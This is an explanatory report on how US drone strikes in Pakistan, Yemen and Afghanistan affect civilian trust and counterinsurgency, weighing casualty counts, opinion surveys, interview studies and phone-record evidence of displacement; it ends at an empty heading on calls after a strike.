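# How drone and robotic warfare affects civilian trust and counterinsurgency

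## What is counterinsurgency by drone, and why would civilian trust matter to it?

Counterinsurgency by drone is the use of armed, remotely flown aircraft against rebels who live among civilians. The United States began the practice in the early 2000s and has used it longest in Pakistan, Yemen and Afghanistan. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of twenty-two countries that have carried out drone strikes and twenty-two more that own armed, reusable drones. Supporters expect drones to kill fighters with few civilian deaths and no risk to the attacker's own troops. Critics expect blowback, in which strikes create more enemies, or more violence, than they remove.

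The U.S. Army and Marine Corps field manual *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014) defines an insurgency as an organised campaign of subversion and violence to seize, nullify or contest political control of a region. Counterinsurgency is the civilian and military effort to defeat and contain the insurgency and address its causes. Insurgents usually start out weaker than the state, so they avoid gathering in open country and blend in with the local population. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, calls this an "identification problem" because the government has more than enough firepower to kill the fighters but cannot tell who they are, though their neighbours often can.

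### Three theories of how force works

One theory holds that information is the scarce resource in counterinsurgency, and that the winner is the side civilians help, either by passing on what they know or by keeping quiet. Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro developed this view in *Small Wars, Big Data*. Griffiths (2019), reviewing the book in *Lessons From the Long War*, explains that the government does not need general loyalty, only a few people at the margin, sometimes just one, who are willing to report and can do so safely. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, trace the idea to counterinsurgency writers of the 1960s, who held that villagers would talk only if the government protected them from the insurgents.

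Under this information theory, civilians should keep giving tips if drone strikes kill only fighters, because those strikes remove people who punish informers, but should give fewer if strikes kill bystanders. Griffiths reports the book's estimate that in Iraq each civilian casualty caused by the coalition was associated with almost one fewer tip a week. Drones also collect intelligence, which could make the attacker less dependent on tips, but they cannot guard an informer's house at night.

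The hearts-and-minds theory holds that civilians side with whoever treats them better, and that a government wins by earning their broad support, not just their tips, through security, services and restraint. On this basis, the 2006 edition of the US manual warned, in a passage quoted by World Politics Review, that airstrikes "can cause collateral damage that turns people against the host-nation government", and that bombings that kill civilians can help insurgents even when they are lawful. The same article noted that General David Petraeus, the officer most closely associated with the manual, later expanded airstrikes in Afghanistan, and the article argued that protecting a population often requires bombing somebody. On this theory, drones should do less damage than heavier bombs, but each civilian death still reduces support for the government well beyond the victim's family.

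The third theory, which can be called the force theory, holds that killing and frightening fighters works whatever civilians think. In Walsh's account, strikes kill leaders and ordinary members, destroy safe houses, and leave survivors moving constantly, using slower means of communication and suspecting one another of spying. Potential recruits see that joining could get them killed, and people who supply money or shelter have reason to stop. Some of this happens without a missile being fired, because fighters who expect to be watched change their behaviour in advance. Researchers call this the anticipatory effect. The theory predicts less insurgent violence where drones fly, even if the people living there detest them.

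Jacqueline Hazelton, then at the US Naval War College, argues in *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies* (International Security, 2017) that governments do not need popular support to defeat insurgents. She examined Malaya, the Dhofar region of Oman and El Salvador, three wars often presented as successes of good government. In each she found little or no reform before the insurgents' defeat and no rise in support for the state. The governments prevailed, or in El Salvador's case survived until a peace agreement, by cutting the flow of supplies from civilians to rebels, often with great brutality. In Malaya the British forced about half a million people into guarded camps. In Malaya and Dhofar the governments also made deals with rival elites, who supplied information and fighters. These cases are awkward support for drone campaigns, because drones can kill a commander but cannot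 resettle a village, control its food or make a deal with a warlord.

Walsh raises another problem for the force theory, which is that the targets adapt. Documents captured from al-Qaeda-linked militants in Mali included advice to move often, shelter under thick trees and use electronic signals to lure drones away.

These theories also differ on which evidence matters. If nine in ten people in a district say in a poll that they hate the strikes, the campaign is in serious trouble under the hearts-and-minds theory. Under the information theory, much depends on whether anyone in the remaining tenth can safely report on insurgents. Under the force theory, the poll has little bearing on the outcome.

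### Three measures of trust

"Trust" therefore needs splitting into things that researchers can observe separately.

Stated attitudes are what people tell an interviewer about the strikes, the government or the armed groups. They are the easiest to collect but also the most prone to distortion, because someone who lives near militants may be afraid to tell a stranger that they approve of a strike.

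Cooperation means helping one side or the other. Informing is the most useful form to study here because soldiers often log the tips they receive, and researchers can compare those logs with the dates of attacks. The logs omit what people would have reported if they'd had a phone or a safe place to speak.

Joining an armed group is the rarest and most secret of the three. Researchers interview fighters or families, or infer recruitment from later violence. Violence is a much looser measure because a group can also attack more often without new recruits.

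The measures can move in different directions. Saeed and Spagat point out in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* that many people could oppose the strikes without believing that the strikes drive anyone to join the militants. They add that much of the country could support the strikes while a small minority hates them enough to take up arms. Even a very small minority can be enough to sustain an armed group.

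### How a strike is made

A drone strike begins with surveillance. The two main American models, the Predator and the larger Reaper, carry video, infrared and signals sensors. A Predator can stay in the air for about 24 hours and normally carries two Hellfire missiles. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London-based news organisation, tracked US strikes for years. It explains that arming what had been a surveillance aircraft was appealing because operators could fix on a target, show the live video to lawyers, and hold fire until bystanders had left.

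How drone strikes are approved depends on the place and the period. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), a government department nominated targets for strikes outside active war zones and made the first judgement on whether they were lawful. Other agencies then reviewed the proposal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released*, killing a "high value" terrorist required near certainty about the target's identity and near certainty that no non-combatant would be hurt, and the president made the final decision. This procedure came after the years with the most strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, so it did not govern many of the strikes researchers have studied.

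The White House's *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes 2017* (2017) replaced it with looser rules that left more decisions to military and CIA officials. Under a later administration, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* returned to separate rules for places outside war zones. In Afghanistan, which was a war zone throughout, commanders could order strikes simply to protect troops under attack.

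Once they have approval, the crew guide a missile onto a vehicle, a house or even a single room. The missile usually hits where they aim it, but they are more often wrong about who is there. On 29 August 2021, a US drone in Kabul destroyed a car that the military had linked to an Islamic State safe house. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children, and the military took three weeks to admit the mistake.

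Drone strikes fall into two kinds, depending on what the attacker believes about the target. In a personality strike, the attacker thinks it knows the target's name. In a signature strike, it doesn't know the names of the people it fires at, but they behave in ways it associates with militants. Saeed and Spagat, drawing on the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, link the growth of signature strikes in Pakistan to President Barack Obama. His predecessor, George W. Bush, had relied on lists of chosen individuals. Under Bush, strikes killed an average of 0.35 militant leaders each, and seven to eight civilians for every leader. Under Obama, they killed an average of 0.18 leaders each, and around two civilians for every leader.

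Gusterson attributes this change to longer observation, which he says spared civilians while widening the target list to low-ranking fighters. Better aircraft and tighter rules may account for part of it. The figures also have a weakness, because when nobody knew the names of the dead, news reports of "militants" may have done little more than repeat the attacker's judgement. Obama administration officials told The New York Times that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise.

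### From remote control to autonomy

People chose the targets in all these campaigns, but the word "drone" doesn't specify who or what chooses them. Under remote control, a person finds the target, decides to attack and fires, and software does little more than help fly the aircraft. With machine-suggested targets, software analyzes surveillance data and proposes targets, which a person accepts or rejects. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, treat this use of AI as a present concern for the US military and list what legislators should ask about it and about protections for civilians. Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects and attacks targets unless a person stops it. A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision.

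Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The approval step poses a practical difficulty because a person who has a few seconds to accept a machine's suggestion is formally in control but may add very little judgement.

### The three campaigns

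The CIA ran almost the whole campaign in Pakistan, and nearly every strike was in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) on the Afghan border. The first, in June 2004, killed the Taliban leader Nek Muhammad in South Waziristan. Saeed and Spagat count 9 strikes from 2005 to 2007, 36 in 2008, a peak of 122 in 2010, and 10 in 2015. The most recent known strike was in July 2018. Pakistan's government protested in public, although it had secretly agreed to some of the strikes.

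The Yemen campaign began in November 2002, when a CIA Predator killed a suspected plotter of the bombing of the warship USS Cole, along with five other people. Regular strikes started in 2009, mainly against al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), and peaked in 2012 while the Yemeni army was trying to retake territory from the group. Bertolotti and colleagues cite at least 375 strikes by 2023. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) describes reports of new US drone strikes on AQAP despite official denials, so the campaign may not be over.

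In Afghanistan, by contrast, drones flew alongside crewed jets and large ground forces, and did so as part of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) until the end of 2014. Military data obtained by Ross and Woods (2012) showed 1,168 drone attacks in Afghanistan, Libya and Iraq over five years, and British crews carried out a significant share of those in Afghanistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes?* (2014) reported that drones carried out about one in five airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2012. United Nations monitors attributed 45 civilian deaths to drones in 2013, more than a third of all civilian deaths from air attacks that year. No public record of individual drone strikes existed for these years, so it is hard to separate the effect of drones from that of other aircraft.

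### Why the counts differ

The Bureau and New America, a Washington research organisation, are two of the most cited trackers. They report similar numbers of strikes in Pakistan but substantially different numbers of civilian deaths.

| Campaign | New America: strikes | New America: civilians among the dead | Bureau: minimum strikes | Bureau: civilians among the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 414 | 245–303 of 2,366–3,702 | 430 | 424–969 of 2,515–4,026 |
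| Yemen, to 2020 | 374 | 115–149 of 1,378–1,775 | 336, including some attacks without drones | 174–225 of 1,020–1,389 |
| Afghanistan, 2015 to early 2020 | – | – | 13,072, by all US aircraft | 300–909 of 4,126–10,076 |

Researchers at the Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute attribute most of the uncertainty to the US government's reluctance to release information. Without official data, trackers rely on news reports and must decide which to believe and how to label the dead. Their choice of reports can change the result. Walsh describes a study of Pakistan by Avery Plaw and Matthew Fricker that found over 26 militants killed for each confirmed civilian when it used Pakistani media, and 19 when it added international media. Labels can also change the result, since New America puts 211 to 328 of the dead in Pakistan in a separate "unknown" category. People involved in the conflict also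 have reasons to mislead. According to The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People*, al-Qaeda and the Taliban have exploited inflated civilian tolls and denied the deaths of their commanders, while anonymous US and Pakistani officials have leaked their own figures.

Official counts are far lower. The US government acknowledged between 65 and 117 non-combatant deaths from all its strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2016. New America counts at least 129 civilians killed in Pakistan alone under Obama. US officials say they have intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, showing that some of the supposed civilians were combatants. Official counting still has gaps. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, finds that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

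The widely repeated total of over 14,000 confirmed US drone strikes between 2001 and 2020 includes strikes by crewed aircraft. Bertolotti and colleagues give this total, citing the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The Bureau's figures do add up to 14,040 strikes, but 13,072 of them (93 percent) were in Afghanistan, where its count includes crewed aircraft. The Bureau's *Changes to how the Bureau calculates Afghan drone and air strike data* (2016) describes a database of attacks by both jets and drones. Its *Afghanistan* log for 2019, which alone has 4,251 strikes, covers "all US air attacks" and files a confirmed attack under "US air or drone strike".

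The total also leaves out the thousand or more drone strikes in Afghanistan before January 2015, when the Bureau began counting there. It includes 968 strikes outside Afghanistan, in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and some of those in Yemen and Somalia did not involve drones. The best-documented part of the American drone war is therefore closer to a thousand strikes than to fourteen thousand, and more than two-fifths of them were in Pakistan.

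## What do Pakistanis think of the strikes, near them and far from them?

Outside the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), most Pakistanis who had an opinion about US drone strikes opposed them. Inside FATA, the evidence conflicts. Household surveys there found that large majorities opposed the strikes. But when the political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed people from North Waziristan, the most heavily struck district, about four in five supported them.

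### Opinion far from the strikes

The most often quoted national figure comes from Pew Research Center's *A Less Gloomy Mood in Pakistan* (2014). In April and May of that year, interviewers asked 1,203 adults face to face whether they approved of the United States using missile strikes from "pilotless aircraft called drones" against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Sixty-six percent disapproved, 3 percent approved and 30 percent gave no opinion.

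For security reasons, the interviewers stayed out of FATA and some other unstable areas, so the sample represents about 82 percent of Pakistani adults. Daniel Silverman, a political scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, put FATA's share of the population at about 2 percent in an article for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. At that size, the national result would have been much the same even if everyone in FATA had supported the strikes. But the omission is a serious problem for using the poll as evidence of what people living under the drones think.

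Sixty-seven percent of Pakistanis polled by Pew agreed that the strikes "kill too many innocent people", and 21 percent agreed that they were necessary to defend Pakistan from extremist groups. That 21 percent was seven times the share who approved of the strikes. A year earlier, 33 percent had thought them necessary and 5 percent had approved. Some Pakistanis evidently thought somebody had to attack the militants but objected to the United States doing it. Few of the objectors can have supported the militants, since only 8 percent of the sample had a favourable view of the Taliban.

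Christine Fair, Karl Kaltenthaler and William Miller had already objected to the way critics of the strikes used Pew's polls. In *You Say Pakistanis Hate Drone War*, they argued that Pakistanis were divided over the strikes and that many supported them. They blamed the Urdu-language media for portraying drones as causing carnage, and American secrecy for leaving that portrayal unanswered. They recommended that the United States acknowledge the programme and argue for it in public.

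Much of this dispute is about who knew that the strikes were happening. A poll can't measure opposition among people who have never heard of a policy, which was a serious problem in 2010. Ahsan Butt of George Mason University, who reviewed Shah's research in *Article Review 108* (2019), accepts that Pew's 2010 results may have captured only a minority's views. But by 2012, 55 percent of Pakistanis had heard at least a little about the strikes, and 97 percent of those called them a bad thing. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that many Pakistanis supported them. Fair and her colleagues have a stronger case if "support" includes people who thought the strikes necessary but would not say that they approved.

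Butt goes further and argues that the strikes were a main cause of hostility to the United States. He points out that the share of Pakistanis with an unfavourable view of the US rose from 68 percent in 2010, the peak year for strikes, to 80 percent in 2012, then fell to 59 percent in 2014 after President Obama cut the number of strikes. He concedes that this is only a correlation. US forces also killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, which angered many Pakistanis for reasons other than the strikes. Opinion of the US also improved less than the later fall suggests. Between 2013 and 2014 the unfavourable share dropped by 13 points, but the favourable share rose by only 3, from 11 to 14 percent, because most of the change came from more people giving no opinion.

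### Surveys inside FATA

The most detailed published survey from the tribal areas is New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow's *Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (2010). In June and July 2010, during the heaviest year of the campaign, interviewers from the Community Appraisal and Motivation Programme (CAMP), a Pakistani non-governmental organisation, spoke to 1,000 adults in 120 villages across all seven of FATA's districts. In North and South Waziristan, where most of the missiles fell, they could interview only men because of local conditions.

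Saeed and Spagat, like other writers, cite this survey as finding that about 90 percent of people in FATA opposed US military operations there. The exact figure is 87 percent, and the question was about American forces pursuing the Taliban and al-Qaeda without the Pakistani military. When interviewers asked about the two militaries working together, opposition fell to 66 percent and support rose from 7 to 28 percent.

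About three-quarters of respondents opposed American drone strikes, nearly all of them strongly, and 22 percent supported them. Forty-eight percent thought the strikes mainly killed civilians, 33 percent thought they killed both civilians and militants, and only 16 percent thought they accurately killed militants. Yet 38 percent favoured Pakistan's own military launching drone strikes in FATA, while 34 percent said it should never do so. So many respondents objected to the United States carrying out the strikes rather than to the use of drones.

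Shah thinks fear of the militants distorted these answers. The survey's tables partly support this, because people were more careful when talking about the Taliban. When asked for their opinion of the Pakistani Taliban, 139 of the 1,000 respondents refused to answer or said they didn't know, compared with 7 when asked about the American military.

On the other hand, 64 percent told the interviewer that they viewed the Pakistani Taliban unfavourably, which a thoroughly frightened population would not have said. Approving of drones may have been more dangerous than criticising the Taliban, because militants killed people they took for American spies. But fear could have hidden an even split on the strikes only if more than a quarter of all respondents had lied in the same direction. Fear probably inflated the opposition, though it is unlikely to have created most of it.

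Other surveys of FATA had similar results. Butt collects two more by CAMP and one that the researcher Farooq Yousaf published in 2017. The CAMP surveys are not entirely independent of the 2010 survey, because CAMP also did the interviewing for that one.

| Where and when | In favour of strikes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan without FATA, 2014 | 3% | 66% |
| FATA, June–July 2010 | 22% | 76% |
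| FATA, 2010 (CAMP's own survey) | 29% | 59% |
| FATA, 2011 (CAMP) | 6% | 63% |
| FATA, 2017 (Yousaf) | 27% | 69% |
| Displaced people from North Waziristan, 2015 (Shah's interviews) | 79% | – |

CAMP's 2011 survey, which gives results for each district, found that support for the strikes was highest in North Waziristan, as Shah notes, but it was small even there. Tahir and Ahmad, in a critique of Shah's work, report that 58 percent of people there said the strikes were never justified, while 16.3 percent said they were always or sometimes justified. Shah puts the second figure at 21 percent. With either figure, people who rejected the strikes outright outnumbered those who accepted them by more than two to one.

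### Shah's interviews in North Waziristan

In June 2014 the Pakistani army launched an offensive against the Taliban that drove some 800,000 people out of North Waziristan and into neighbouring districts, where a researcher could reach them. In *Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here's Why*, Shah (2016) reported on 147 long interviews he held with adults from North Waziristan in the summer and winter of 2015. Seventy-nine percent endorsed the drones, and 64 percent, including several people from villages close to strike sites, believed the strikes hit militants accurately.

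Accounts of this research give two sample sizes, 147 and 167, because Shah added interviews later. The total had reached its final count of 167 by the time of *Drone Blowback* (2018), and Butt gives the same number for the academic article of that year. Shah published the 79 and 64 percent with the earlier count of 147, so those figures represent roughly 116 and 94 people.

Shah found his interviewees by snowball sampling, asking each person to put him in touch with others. In his reply to Tahir and Ahmad, he explained that people from a war zone were more likely to discuss drones with a stranger if somebody they trusted had vouched for him. He tried to balance the sample by including people from different occupations and political parties, Islamist ones among them, but said from the start that it did not represent the whole population.

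The method makes sense for hearing views that people would not share with a survey interviewer, but it is a poor way to measure how common those views are. Tahir and Ahmad complain that Shah quoted his percentages alongside those from random surveys, which invited readers to treat the two as equivalent. Saeed and Spagat point out that his sample leaned towards elders, lawyers, reporters, officials and students. The Taliban targeted these groups, which gave their members more reason than most to welcome a missile aimed at the Taliban. Referrals may have skewed the sample further, since frightened people tend to recommend others whose views they know. Including members of Islamist parties helps, but a local party organiser is still a prominent person with something to fear from armed rivals.

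Shah rejected the 2010 survey partly because fighting had displaced much of FATA's population before the interviews. Butt finds this objection strange because Shah's own sample consisted entirely of displaced people.

The surveys and interviews also took place at different times. CAMP's fieldworkers visited in 2010 and 2011, when strikes were frequent and many were signature strikes. Shah's interviewees were looking back in 2015, after strikes had become rare and the army had broken the Taliban's hold on the district. Many of them blamed the signature strikes before 2012 for the occasional high death tolls. *Precise and Popular* (Ansari 2022) describes people in the north-west who opposed the strikes in the early years and warmed to them between 2009 and 2011. Some of the difference between the surveys and the interviews could therefore reflect a real change of opinion, although people's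 memories of a war also change once one side has lost.

People who "endorsed" the strikes may have meant only that drones were better than the alternatives. Shah says that most locals preferred drones to the Pakistani army's ground and air offensives, which did far more damage to homes and lives. A student from the town of Mir Ali told him that, after the government had abandoned people to the Taliban, drones were "the closest thing to getting your prayers answered". Somebody who thinks this way could also tell CAMP that the strikes were never justified, because a person can consider drones the least bad option and still think the strikes are wrong.

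The finding that 64 percent called the strikes accurate also needs careful interpretation. Over two-thirds of Shah's interviewees said that most of the civilians killed were known sympathisers or collaborators of the militants. Someone who holds that view can call a strike accurate even if it killed a man who had never carried a gun, whose death casualty trackers might well record as civilian.

Tahir and Ahmad object to the exercise on moral grounds, arguing that a majority should not decide questions of life and death and that it is macabre to ask people to choose between the army's shells and American missiles. Shah answers that the people of North Waziristan were caught between the two and were entitled to a preference. He may be right, but he does not claim that the preference amounted to trust. He writes that his interviewees approved of the strikes because they hated the militants and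 felt betrayed by their own government, and he denies that the campaign was winning hearts and minds.

The interviews still show that support for the strikes in North Waziristan was real and that some of it was strong. The 79 percent figure does not show how common that support was, and the only district-level survey suggests that it was a minority view in 2011.

### Silverman's explanation

Silverman tries to reconcile the two camps by arguing that they studied different people. In Silverman's account, people near the violence have better information and a stronger motive to get the facts right, while people far away rely on partisan media and their existing loyalties. Someone in North Waziristan can see what a missile hit and ask the neighbours who was inside, and needs to know who the drones are targeting because a mistake about which house or truck to avoid could be fatal. Someone in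 Lahore, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest strike, loses nothing by believing whatever fits their opinion of the United States.

Silverman argues that civilians outside the line of fire base their beliefs about a violent event mainly on their prior political loyalties and less on what happened. He tested this part of the theory with a survey experiment in *What Shapes Civilian Beliefs about Violent Events* (2019). The Institute for Public Opinion Research, an Islamabad firm, interviewed a random sample of 1,000 adults across Pakistan's four provinces in December 2014. The sample left out FATA, so the experiment cannot show whether people close to the strikes think differently.

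The chapter on Pakistan in Silverman's book *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2024) argues that the drone campaign was fairly precise, that most Pakistanis wrongly believed it was indiscriminate, and that people in the tribal areas did not share this mistake. It also argues that this mistaken belief was among the strongest drivers of opposition to the strikes.

That last claim is based on national surveys between 2009 and 2012, with up to 2,976 responses. According to the book's appendix, people who believed that the strikes killed too many civilians were 23 percentage points more likely to call them "very bad", after adjusting for factors such as their view of the United States. Believing that the strikes were militarily necessary changed the chance of any given answer by at most 8 points, and believing that they violated Pakistan's sovereignty changed it by at most 4.

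These results show that people who believed the strikes were indiscriminate also tended to oppose them, but not which came first. Silverman's own theory is that people who dislike the United States will come to believe its strikes are indiscriminate, so opposition may also have led to the belief. Adjusting for attitudes to America deals with part of this problem, but it can't account for people who disliked the strikes for some other reason and then accepted the worst stories about them.

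It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Silverman compares four databases of casualties in Pakistan. If everyone of unknown status is counted as a civilian, the figures imply that strikes killed 3.7 militants for each civilian in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data, 3.9 in the University of Massachusetts database, 4.6 in New America's and 16.7 in the Long War Journal's. The Long War Journal is an American website that draws heavily on US intelligence sources, and Silverman treats its ratio as an upper limit. Some of the spread comes from definitions. The Bureau counts people whom the press calls "tribesmen" as civilians and sets adulthood at eighteen, while New America lists tribesmen as unknown and sets adulthood at fourteen.

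By any of these counts, a person who thought that drones killed mostly civilians was wrong. But somebody could know that about one in five of the dead was a civilian, as the Bureau's figures indicate, and still agree that the strikes killed "too many innocent people", because how many is too many is a moral question. In the book's introduction, Silverman limits his theory to factual rather than moral beliefs, but a survey item about "too many" deaths mixes the two. The databases are also an imperfect standard for deciding who was misinformed, because they rest on press reports.

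The evidence fits the theory less well for people living near the strikes. In the 2010 survey of FATA, 48 percent said that drones mainly killed civilians, a share that should have been lower if living close to the strikes corrected people's beliefs. Silverman could reply that most of FATA was not close to the strikes, since 71 percent of them fell on North Waziristan alone. CAMP's 2011 results partly fit this, as opposition in North Waziristan was 5 points below the FATA average. But in South Waziristan, which had the second-highest number of strikes, 71.1 percent said the strikes were never justified, 8 points above the average, so distance alone can't explain opposition there.

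The evidence for the theory is stronger in Iraq, where Silverman used a 2016 survey of 3,500 people, taken during the US-led air campaign against Islamic State. He looked at claims that were much easier to check, such as the claim that the coalition's airstrikes mainly helped Islamic State. People who had spent longer living under the group, and so under the bombing, were less likely to believe them. Between the least and most exposed people, agreement fell by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect is modest and smaller than the gap between Shia Arabs and other Iraqis, but it supports the idea that experience corrects some false beliefs about who is being bombed, though not necessarily that it leads people to accept the bombing.

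### Trust between neighbours

The strikes could change opinion of the United States, and they also affected how much people in Waziristan trusted one another. When a missile hit a house, militants asked who had told the Americans that a commander was inside. An intercepted phone call or the drone's camera might have revealed him, but the militants could not know this, so every accurate strike gave them a reason to look for an informer.

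In *Directorate S*, a history of the war that Butt quotes, the journalist Steve Coll writes that paranoia then spread around Miranshah and Mir Ali, the two towns that suffered most of the attacks. The Taliban turned on the maliks, the tribal elders who had long run the local economy. Gunmen killed hundreds of maliks and their relatives, and tortured some into confessing that they had spied for the CIA. Tahir and Ahmad note that Amnesty International also documented militants accusing people of spying and killing them in retaliation for strikes.

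Drones did not cause all of these deaths. In Coll's account, the Taliban also wanted control of the maliks' smuggling and contracting businesses, and accusing a rival of spying was a convenient way to remove him. The killings still complicate both sides of the argument about local opinion. Shah cites the murder of suspected spies as a reason why people hated the Taliban and welcomed the drones. Butt replies that if strikes set off a hunt for informers in which hundreds died, the campaign did serious harm that Shah misses by counting only new anti-American militants as blowback. According to the information theory of counterinsurgency, the killings also do military harm, because they teach everybody else to keep quiet.

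The best-known account of daily life under the drones is *Living Under Drones*, which law clinics at Stanford and New York University published in 2012 after more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts. Residents said that drones flew overhead at all hours and that people suspected their neighbours of planting tracking chips to guide missiles. They said some people avoided funerals and other gatherings in case a group of men looked like a militant meeting from the air. Some also hesitated to help the wounded, because a second missile might follow the first.

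The gatherings that people avoided included the jirga, the council of elders that settles disputes over land, debts and killings. In the 2010 survey, 83 percent of respondents in FATA said that government by the local jirga was an important goal. They had reason to be afraid, because a strike hit a jirga at Datta Khel in North Waziristan in March 2011. Butt cites that attack as an example of drones killing dozens of civilians at once. If elders cannot safely meet, neighbours have one less way to settle a quarrel before it turns violent, and an accusation of spying is harder to answer.

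Fair and Shah have both criticised *Living Under Drones*, and its main weakness is how its witnesses were found. The Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a Pakistani legal charity that represented the families of people killed by drones, arranged many of the interviews with victims. Reprieve, a British charity that campaigned against the strikes, had first proposed the study. The researchers could not travel freely in Waziristan, so they met residents elsewhere in Pakistan. A charity looking for clients will find people who have suffered, and some of the witnesses had a legal claim to support. Shah's interviews have much the same problem, but are biased in the opposite direction. The testimony is good evidence that people feared their neighbours and avoided meetings, but it cannot show how many did.

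Shah's own research partly supports this testimony. Most of the people he interviewed favoured the strikes, but almost a quarter said that drones harmed residents psychologically. A journalist who had long reported from North Waziristan told him that people felt the drones were "always watching us" and could strike at any time. Fair doubts that drones alone caused the distress, because the same people were also living with the Taliban and the Pakistani army's operations.

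## What do strikes do to daily life and opinion in Yemen?

Mobile phone records show that thousands of Yemenis left the area after US drone strikes between 2010 and 2012, even when no civilian deaths were recorded. The evidence on Yemenis' opinions of the strikes is weaker, because it comes from small numbers of interviews and from polls mostly about other topics. In the interviews, people expressed a lot of anger at the strikes, including people who also opposed AQAP, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

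### How phone records reveal movement

When someone makes a call, the phone company logs the time, the two numbers and the towers that carried it. The company knows where its towers are, so a day's worth of these call detail records shows roughly where a phone has been. The records don't include what people said.

Bertolotti and colleagues analysed more than 12 billion call and text records from a major Yemeni phone company, covering January 2010 to October 2012. Anonymous codes replaced the phone numbers. The company had about 6 million subscribers across every populated district, a number equal to nearly half of Yemen's adults. Families often shared a phone, so one subscriber could represent a household.

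The researchers calculated two measures from the records. The first, which they call mobility, is the total distance between the towers a phone used in a day. If a farmer calls from his village in the morning, from a market 10 km away at noon and from the village again in the evening, his mobility that day is 20 km. The second is the distance between the phone and the place where the missile landed, which shows whether the phone's owner left the area and came back.

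A subscriber counted as exposed to a strike if they made a call within 15 miles (24 km) of it during the strike period. The missiles have a blast radius of about 20 metres, so most exposed people were in no danger of being hit. Radii from 5 to 30 miles gave similar results. The study covers 74 of the 108 US strikes that trackers recorded in those months. The other 34, including the one that killed the American-born AQAP propagandist Anwar al-Awlaki, fell in rural areas without phone coverage.

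To compare movement before and after a strike, the researchers used an event study. This lines up all 74 strikes so that each falls on day zero, then estimates how far exposed people moved on each day from a week before to three weeks after. In simplified form, the model is:

movement around strike *s* on day *t* = *a*(*s*) + *b*(*t*) + error

Here *a*(*s*) is the usual level of movement around that strike, which accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a mountain village and a port. The researchers want to know *b*(*t*), the extra movement on day *t* compared with two days before the strike.

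*b*(*t*) measures the effect of a strike only if people were not already changing their movements and nothing else that makes people move happened at the same time. The first condition seems to hold, because movement was flat in the week before a strike. The researchers also found that the strikes did not overlap with events such as AQAP attacks or known US ground operations.

The war between the Yemeni army and AQAP, during which the strikes peaked, is harder to rule out. The researchers cite 545,000 people displaced by it. Because the war lasted for months, it can't easily explain why movement jumped on the exact day of a strike, but it could explain why some people were still away weeks later.

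### Who moved, and for how long

On the day of a strike, exposed subscribers moved 6.47 km more than usual, an increase of 24 percent. The uncertainty range for this estimate is about 4 to 9 km. Three weeks later, they were still moving about 2.5 km a day more than before.

Across the 74 strikes, 4,519 phone subscribers, or 5.3 percent of those exposed, left the area and stayed away for at least a day. About half returned home within five days, but roughly a quarter, over 1,000 people, were still away after a month. The average strike exposed about 1,150 subscribers, of whom 61 left and 14 stayed away for a month. The real numbers were probably higher, because the records miss people without phones and customers of other companies.

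Nearly all of those who left were probably civilians. Ninety-seven percent went to government-held territory, whereas AQAP fighters tended to retreat towards the group's strongholds.

*Hidden Costs of Precision*, the researchers' summary for general readers, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes one strike in more detail. Shortly after midnight on 18 March 2012, a drone hit Khanfar Mountain, near the southern town of Ja'ar. It killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, no civilians. Within 24 hours, about one in twenty nearby civilians had left.

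Nearly 90 percent of the strikes had no recorded civilian casualties, and people moved after those strikes too. Some civilian deaths in remote places may have gone unrecorded, but that is unlikely to explain a pattern across so many strikes. Strikes that killed civilians displaced more people. A month after a strike that killed ten civilians, about 41 more people were away than after a strike that killed none. That estimate depends on very few cases, since only about eight of the 74 strikes had recorded civilian casualties.

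People did not seem to get used to the strikes. Bertolotti and colleagues found no major difference between strikes early and late in the period, between daytime and nighttime strikes, or between strikes that killed a senior militant and those that did not.

The researchers' method of measuring movement may have inflated some of these figures. A phone appears in the records only when somebody uses it, and people called more after a strike, so the records may include trips that would otherwise have been missed, which could explain part of the 24 percent increase. The displacement figures are less vulnerable because they depend on where a phone is rather than how often its owner uses it.

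But the displacement figures count people as exposed based on where they made a call, not where they lived. They could therefore include a lorry driver who phoned home while passing through and would have left the area anyway. Jacob Shapiro, a co-author of *Small Wars, Big Data*, raised this issue in *Comments on "The Social Network Effects of Drone Strikes"* (2020), his review of an early draft for a workshop that year. He asked how many people had homes near a strike, so that readers could compare the 4,519 with the local population. The published article gives a percentage of callers, not of local residents.

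### Calls after a strike

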